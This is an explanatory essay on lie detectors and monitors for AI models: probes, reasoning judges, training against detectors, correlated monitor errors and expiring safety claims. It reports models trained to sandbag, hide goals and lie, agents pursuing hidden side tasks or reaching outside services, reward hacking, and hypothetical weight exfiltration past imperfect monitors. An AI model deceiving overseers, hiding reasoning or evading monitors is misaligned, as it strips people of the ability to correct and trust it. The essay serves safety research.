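A monitor that reads internal activity needs even less general ability. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

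score = w · h + b

h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If there were only two activations, h = (0.2, 1.5), with w = (1, 2) and b = −2.5, the score would be 0.2 + 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.7. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−score), turns this into an estimated probability of 67% that the model is lying.

To train the probe, researchers collect activations from responses they have labelled honest or deceptive, then adjust the probe's weights until the deceptive responses tend to score higher than the honest ones. They also have to choose a threshold, and often use the score that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed.

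A typical probe has a few thousand weights and contains no knowledge of the subject the model is discussing. If it works, an overseer can catch a lie about chemistry without knowing any chemistry. But researchers must first catch or arrange some lies to train the probe on, and new lies must produce similar activity inside the model.

### Instructed lies across 31 models

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested two probes, the reasoning judge, and a detector that uses a model's answers to unrelated questions.

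- **The Apollo probe** reads internal activity while the model gives its answer. The researchers trained it on true and false statements of fact that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe** reads internal activity at the moment when the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied. Its training examples included models that confessed and models that kept up the lie.
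- **The unrelated-questions detector** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. A classifier then examines how strongly the model leaned towards each answer.

In the first test, the researchers gave 31 models trivia questions with instructions that led them either to answer honestly or to lie. The test had about 5,000 cases and used 64 instructions of each kind, with motives ranging from pressure to role-play. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie, which is some evidence that it knew the truth.

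The models ranged from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to be more accurate on models that scored higher on an index of general ability. The rank correlations between ability and detector accuracy ran from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

This is the opposite of what the argument about weaker overseers predicts. A probe doesn't become more capable when the suspect model does, so the capability gap widened, yet detection improved. This is plausibly because a more capable model represents the difference between honest and dishonest answers more clearly, which makes it easier for a simple probe to find. The result for the reasoning judge is less relevant to weak overseers, since GPT-5.5 Pro was probably more capable than most or all of the models it judged.

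### Lies that training instilled

A model instructed to lie may differ from one that has learned to lie. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. One deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, another made up citations on AI safety, and others believed that the user was male or female. Each denied the behaviour when asked about it directly.

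The researchers described a hidden behaviour in a model's instructions and collected its responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model lightly edited these responses, and the researchers then trained the original model to produce them without the instructions. One organism was trained to assume that its user was a woman. When the user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, "allée". When the user asked whether it believed she was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew, but answered that it had no information.

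The table gives median scores on instructed lies and on the organisms' lies, using the same underlying models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

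The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, meaning it still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. Much of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary answers. Finding a better threshold would have required labelled examples of the lies the overseer was trying to detect.

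To test whether training had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave untrained models the instructions about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector did badly on these models too, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training had weakened its signal.

The judge that read the reasoning did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the way the researchers selected the test cases favoured it.

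### Why checking beliefs is circular

Researchers can label a false denial as a lie only if they establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test a detector only on lies that another method has already exposed.

Cooney and colleagues mostly used the written reasoning for this. They discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, then scored a judge that read the same reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and mentions the hidden belief in its reasoning for 60 of them. A judge that catches 90% of those 60 lies and 10% of the other 40 would have a hit rate of 90% in the filtered test but catch only 58 of the 100 lies overall. Without the filter, though, the researchers couldn't be sure that the other 40 were lies rather than conditioned reflexes.

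The researchers had also trained the organisms on examples of such reasoning, so a model might have learned to write about a belief it did not hold. To check this, they set new tasks in which the belief would be useful but nobody asked about it, such as a translation in which the grammar depends on the user's gender. The two groups of gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% and 78% of these cases. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including one disguised as a job interview puzzle. These results are fairly good evidence that the beliefs had spread beyond the training examples, although they still come partly from written reasoning.

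The encouraging trend across the 31 models may not extend to trained lies. Every instructed lie came with a prompt that encouraged lying, and a detector could be responding to the effects of that prompt instead of the lie. The organisms were all based on two closely related 27-billion-parameter models, so they can't be used to determine how detection of trained lies changes with ability. No one had trained the models against the detectors, either.

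Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope is that detectors will add useful evidence to an investigation that also uses other methods, and the results are compatible with this hope. The stronger hope is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Such claims could support an argument that a model is safe even if the overseer could not otherwise understand it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors are far from supporting them.

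### Broader training for probes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later got much better results from probes on some of the same organisms. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model should know to be false, and in almost every case the transcript or common knowledge was enough to show that it was false. They also tried larger probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

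They first tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On the two sets of tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions. The difference was larger when thresholds were set for a 1% false-alarm rate. On one large model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a leading text monitor did.

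The probes did worst on the smallest model in each family and generally improved with size, matching the trend for instructed lies. They also took far less compute to run than a large monitor. However, the text monitors had no access to the agents' reasoning, so the comparison does not show that probes are better than a monitor that reads the reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested seven organisms from the UK study and one of their own. They asked each about a goal it had and goals it did not have. The same denial could be a lie from one organism and the truth from another, so someone reading only the reply could not tell whether it was a lie. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, with a median of about 0.91 across all eight.

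This is well above the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their two probes, but the test cases differed. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a reasoning monitor flagged and the honest denials that it cleared, so readable reasoning influenced the selection here too. A much simpler method did as well as the probe, with a median of 0.913. It compared how likely the model was to admit having been untruthful with how likely it was to deny it.

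The failures suggest that a probe may miss false statements when the model believes them. The probe scored only 0.63 on the organism that underperforms in maths, but 0.93 once the conversation included an example of that behaviour. The organism may not have believed that it underperformed until it saw the example. The researchers' own organism secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally with users of the free service. When asked about this goal, it gave false denials. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users, perhaps because the model did not believe it had the goal when talking to free users. An overseer who questions a model in the wrong setting could therefore miss a hidden goal even with a working probe.

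Reading internal activity most clearly helped where a monitor might have shared the suspect's errors. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and a monitor trained the same way might accept them. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that all their probes separated these false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

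### Probes that score honest answers as lies

Other tests show that a probe can fail badly outside the setting in which it was trained. In July 2026, the research organisations Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric held a contest in which 19 teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a research group that competed, later tested five of its linear probes on a wider range of deception datasets. Each probe did well in some settings but scored significantly below chance in at least one.

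A detector that performs below chance tends to give honest answers higher suspicion scores than lies. On one of the contest's datasets, a baseline Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen and 0.34 for Gemma. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.66 for Gemma but lower it to 0.15 for Qwen, so an overseer has to know in advance whether to reverse them.

One cause is that a probe may learn something that merely accompanied the lies in its training data. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that deny knowing an answer. A detector built from role-played liars of this kind had learned the wording of a denial, so it flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether it was true or false.

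To remove this clue, they put the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then used the difference in internal activity as a detector. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the six detectors they evaluated caught at least half of the lies on any model.

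The probes trained by Hollinsworth and colleagues may have succeeded largely because they were trained on varied examples, since performance kept improving as the researchers added data. But the researchers did not test the probes on the contest's datasets, so it is unclear whether the probes would also have reversed.

EleutherAI relied mainly on a weak judge. In one track of the contest, teams could not see the suspect's internal activity and had to use a judge with 9 billion parameters. EleutherAI's judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect's reply, then broke the reply into separate claims and decided whether it was honest. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.926 on the contest's public leaderboard, and adding information from the suspect's internal activity raised that only to 0.945. The procedure mattered a great deal. On the harder of the two datasets, EleutherAI's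 judge scored between 0.86 and 0.92, while the organisers' own judge had scored between 0.53 and 0.61.

The judge succeeded partly because it knew the same facts as the suspect. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect could answer, by pairing each with an identical reply in which the suspect said it did not know. Judges from three model families still separated the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking only whether a judge could answer the question worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.82, because the suspect probably knew the answer if the judge did.

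This shortcut becomes less useful as the capability gap widens. A weak judge can guess that a stronger model knows the capital of Wyoming, but it can't guess in the same way about a result the stronger model recently discovered. Most of the lies in the contest concerned facts that a judge could check, so success there is limited evidence about overseers that know much less than the deceiver.

### What happens when developers train against a detector

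A developer who catches a model lying will want to train it to stop. But if training rewards the model for passing a lie detector, the model may learn either to be honest or to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

They used about 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful answer with a deceptive one. A simulated labeller valued an undetected lie at 2, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector always caught a share *t* of the lies, a lie would earn on average

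2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever *t* is above one-third, so even a mediocre detector would make honesty the better strategy. But *t* can fall if the model tries many answers during training, since training favours the lies the detector misses.

The results fit this explanation. When the model learned from its own attempts, deception rates could exceed 85%, and the detector missed the lies. The same method produced honest models if the detector's hit rate was high enough or if a strong penalty kept the model close to its original, more honest behaviour. When the model learned only from a fixed set of answers, the deception rate stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates.

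The follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, though some of the smallest models' apparent lies may have been confusion. But if the detector had still caught 99% of lies, undetected deception would have been at most 1%, even if every response were a lie. So the remaining lies must have been much harder for it to catch than the ones it was tested on.

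The detector also has to match the task. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from the Llama model and 1.9% from the Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. An overseer who cannot check that many false alarms would have to raise the threshold and miss more lies.

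### What training does to written reasoning

Penalising the reasoning itself carries a similar risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

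Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number left unmentioned would have risen from 112 to about 459. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a small improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

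Removing such penalties may not be enough. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks with faulty rewards, without rewarding or punishing anything in their reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the permitted length, while their reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward.

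These models may not have been hiding anything. Training changed their outputs, but their reasoning still followed the prompt. If a model holds no belief that contradicts its reasoning, a probe for lying may find nothing either. Claude Mythos 5's statements that its surroundings were simulated could be a similar case.

Anwar and colleagues also found that, in two of their three main tasks, reasoning became less informative even without pressure from a monitor. Rewarding the model for satisfying a monitor made the problem worse in all three. They then added a reward for reasoning that made the final answer easier to predict. This kept the monitor accurate, eliminated or prevented cheating in two tasks, and reduced it in the third. Yan and Hewitt improved monitoring by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points on their two measures. They added to the prompt a description of what the reward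 seemed to favour, which taught the models to mention it.

Developers can therefore make a model's reasoning more or less useful to a weak overseer, but they may not know how well the model can already control what it writes there. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and people discovered this only after its release because no benchmark for it existed yet. The model's ranking on general ability would not have revealed it.

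### Translating internal activity into words

A probe gives an overseer a score but no explanation of what the model was doing. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, which could reveal a plan that is absent from the written reasoning. The company says such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. A weak overseer could read the translation far more easily than a list of activations. But the translation could be wrong or incomplete, and the overseer would have to trust the model that produced it.

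## What follows for oversight by monitoring

A company that monitors its AI models has to judge an enormous number of runs (attempts by a model at a task), most of them presumably honest. The monitor is often less capable than the model, so it matters who controls the evidence, how capable a monitor must be to interpret it, and what can destroy it.

| Kind of evidence | Who controls it | Ability needed to read it | What destroys it |
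|---|---|---|---|
| Manner, such as voice or expression | The deceiver | More ability hardly helps, because the signs are weak | Practice, or a liar who always looks honest |
| Consistency | The deceiver chooses the answers and the overseer the questions | Little, since software can compare answers | A prepared story, very short answers, or copies that share their answers |
| Outside records | Whoever runs the recording system | Little for a date or price, more for a technical action | Tampering, missing entries, or a deceiver that knows what the records show |
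| Proofs | The deceiver supplies the proof and the overseer chooses the statement | Little to run a checker, much to write a complete statement | A gap in the statement, or a fault in the checker |
| Written reasoning | The deceiver writes it, and the developer's training shapes it | Enough to follow the reasoning and recognise wrongdoing | Training that penalises or distorts it, or a deceiver that controls what it writes there |
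| Internal activity | The developer records it, but training can change it | Little to read a score, much to establish what the score means | Training against the detector, or lies unlike the ones it learned from |

Deciding what to check can take more ability than reading the result, but trusted people or systems can help a weak overseer decide in advance.

Developers can also destroy evidence by accident, as Google did when a penalty affected a model's written reasoning. A more able deceiver adds the risk of deliberate tampering. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of traces in reasoning and logs. In an OpenAI report that Rein links to, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and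 a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Rein still argues that companies should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other critical security system.

### When deception is rare

Suppose a company runs a model 1,000,000 times and 100 of the runs are deceptive. Its monitor has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, close to the corrected score of the probe that Cooney and colleagues re-examined. The monitor flags 70 of the deceptive runs and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 70 of its 10,069 alerts, about 0.7%, are real.

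If each alert takes a person 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Reviewers who have time for only 1,000 alerts, chosen at random, will find about 7 of the 100 deceptive runs. They can do better by starting with the highest suspicion scores, as long as the most dangerous lies don't get low scores.

For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest run in 14,000. To measure a false-alarm rate that low, the company would need a very large set of runs that it knew to be honest.

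### What a second monitor adds

The company could send every run to a second monitor with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, and review only the runs that both flag. If the monitors' errors are independent, both flag 49 deceptive runs (70% of 70) and about 100 honest ones (1% of 9,999), so about a third of the alerts are real. But 51 deceptive runs escape, compared with 30 with one monitor.

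Most of this gain disappears if the monitors make the same mistakes. Let p be the chance that each monitor flags a given kind of run, and r the correlation between their verdicts on runs of that kind. The chance that both flag the same run is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is 0.01 for honest runs and 0.70 for deceptive ones. The table assumes the same correlation for both.

| Correlation between the monitors' verdicts | Deceptive runs that both flag | Honest runs that both flag | Share of joint alerts that are real |
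|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 53 | 2,080 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 66 | 8,019 | 0.8% |

If two monitors' false alarms have a correlation of even 0.2, both monitors will flag the same honest run about 20 times as often as they would if they were independent. The increase is this large because independent monitors would very rarely flag the same honest run.

Alternatively, the company could miss fewer lies by reviewing every run that either monitor flags. Together, the two monitors would miss 9 of the 100 deceptive runs if their errors were independent, but about 26 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, hardly fewer than the 30 that one monitor misses.

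Language models learn from much of the same text, by similar methods, so they may well share blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Removing the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the result almost unchanged. These figures describe how far forecasts were off, so they can't be used directly in a calculation about yes-or-no alerts, but they are a strong reason not to assume that monitors' errors are independent.

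Choosing more capable models may make shared errors more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if both were accurate overall, or if they shared a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for their accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different kind of network might not be enough to make the mistakes diverse again.

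None of these three studies tested monitors looking for lies. In one example of the danger, the monitor that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 incident accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. A second monitor reading the same text could easily have accepted it too.

Detectors that use different kinds of evidence, such as a probe and a program that checks the log, are less likely to fail on the same cases. A company can test this by running both on the same labelled cases and counting how often both are wrong. The result may not hold for a new deceiver that has learned to avoid both.

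### Many attempts or one success

People disagree about how much protection an imperfect monitor gives, partly because they have different kinds of harm in mind. A monitor is most useful against a deceiver that has to lie repeatedly. If it catches each attempt with probability h, the chance that it catches at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − h)^n

| Chance of catching each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
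|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 99.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

A monitor that misses nine lies in ten will probably catch at least one lie from a model that lies 20 times. One confirmed case can lead the company to search old transcripts, restrict the model or change its training.

The formula assumes the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the monitor always catches 70% of the ways to deceive it and never catches the other 30%. Its average hit rate is still 70%. But a deceiver that picks one method and keeps using it has a 30% chance of never being caught, however many times it lies. Copies of the same model may well pick the same method.

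A person also has to review the alerts. If reviewers have time for only a tenth of them, a 70% hit rate falls to an effective 7%, and the chance of confirming at least one of ten attempts is about 52%.

Monitoring might also deter a model from deceiving, if the model expects bad consequences from being caught. The evidence is mixed. Telling the large seller in the car sale about the monitor sometimes led it to confess but did not reduce the number of alerts, and many of the Hugging Face agents tried to fool the scorer they imagined. A model that strongly prioritizes finishing its task may treat a monitor as another obstacle to get around.

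Sceptics begin with harms that require only one successful attempt. Suppose an agent tries to copy a model's parameters to a computer outside the company. If monitoring catches 70% of attempts, the first has a 30% chance of going unnoticed, and catching a later attempt does not undo the copy. Even a flagged attempt may succeed if nobody responds in time. In the OpenAI case that Rein cites, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it.

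The two sides can agree on the monitor's hit rate and still disagree about monitoring. Suppose the monitor has a 99% chance of catching each of 100 independent attempts. It is almost certain to catch at least one, but there is also a 63% chance that it misses at least one. The likely catch matters if it leads people to stop the remaining attempts in time, while the possible miss matters if all the attempts happen before anyone can react.

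If a harmful plan needs three separate deceptions and the monitor has an independent 70% chance of catching each, the chance that it misses all three is 0.3³, or about 3%. An overseer can therefore rely more on monitoring when a harmful plan requires many steps and people can reverse the early ones.

### What a clean record can establish

A confirmed catch shows that a model has deceived someone at least once, but it is much harder to conclude anything from the absence of catches.

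Suppose reviewers examine every alert from the million runs and confirm no deception. If the company should have expected three confirmed catches, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. With a hit rate of 70%, it would expect three catches from about 4 deceptive runs, so a clean record is fairly good evidence that there were no more than about 4. With a hit rate of 10%, the same record is compatible with about 30 deceptive runs, and with a hit rate of 1%, about 300. If the deceiver is so skilful that the hit rate is zero, the record sets no limit on the number of deceptive runs.

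The company therefore needs to know the monitor's hit rate against this particular model. Tests on weaker models may overstate it, because the monitor may catch a stronger model's lies less often. The argument that overseers will see clumsy lies first is meant to make up for this missing evidence.

The number of alerts can also help reveal deception before anyone reviews them. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, an honest model would cause about 10 alerts in 1,000 runs, and usually between 4 and 16. A model that deceives in 2% of its runs would cause about 24, which would be hard to explain by chance. But 100 deceptive runs in a million would add only about 69 alerts to the 10,000 expected from an honest model, and chance alone often changes that total by 100 or more. So counting alerts can reveal frequent deception but not rare deception. It also requires the false-alarm rate on honest runs to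 stay the same from one model to the next.

A monitor that is not working also produces a clean record. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap, not noticed earlier, in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure, about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Companies can look for such gaps without knowing what a stronger model is thinking, by planting test cases and checking that the alerts arrive.

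### Why a safety claim can expire

A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, because safeguards would stop it, or because it would not try to. The first argument can be sound for one model and fail for the next, even if no one made a mistake.

Much of the current case for safety seems to depend on models' limited capabilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from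 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

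Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The second is that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all their behaviour without the company knowing. The report bases this second claim on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how Anthropic trained its current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. The third is that if a model were misaligned after all, Anthropic's safeguards, which include monitoring staff use and blocking actions outright, would probably limit the harm.

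Anthropic judges that each line of support for the second claim makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the lines of evidence could fail separately, but, like two monitors, they might fail together. A model that could hide its aims from tests might look safe in the current assessment, and similar models might have looked safe in earlier ones.

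The company is also less confident in its safeguards in the hardest case, unknown misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour. It considers catastrophic harm from use inside the company only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in that case, compared with "likely to be mitigated" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some situations. Among the limitations it lists are that models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz welcomes this openness but complains that the company concedes objections in the report without changing its conclusions.

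In an assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated that it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the assessment's evidence. Every monitoring result depends on a similar assumption, which is easiest to defend when a model fails at difficult deception despite having every reason to try. A test provides much weaker evidence when the model might gain by appearing less able.

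A safety claim about a particular model can become better supported as evidence accumulates after its release. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. But METR considered the report's evidence inadequate and relied instead on what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests. This later evidence strengthened the claim about Opus 4.6, but it could not strengthen a similar claim about a more capable successor.

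Companies can limit this problem by stating which models a claim covers. In a 2025 report on sabotage, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion would also hold for future models within a specified scope (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). But it is hard to notice when a model has left that scope. In November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low on 15 July, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Even with extensive non-public data, METR published this review almost four months after that date.

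The claim that monitoring can catch deception has to be re-established for new models, even if current ones behave well. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned to him, but that he was still very worried about future ones.

OpenAI wants companies to set out such arguments as safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes these as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The September 2026 guidelines call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. They describe a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing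 frontier AI risk* described using safety cases alongside containment during research, close monitoring of internal use, and further protections after release. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

A safety case could make it easier to notice when a claim no longer applies. It might state, for instance, that a monitor caught at least 90% of staged lies by a named model, and that the company will repeat the test whenever it changes the training or gives the model more powerful tools. If the new test failed or was never run, readers would know that the old claim had expired. But the staged lies may still not resemble the ones a stronger model would tell.

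In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' current claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may only have taught models to do well on the available tests. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

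At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on safety checks that a developer must pass before building more capable systems. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open what threshold a company would have to meet and how it would show that it had.
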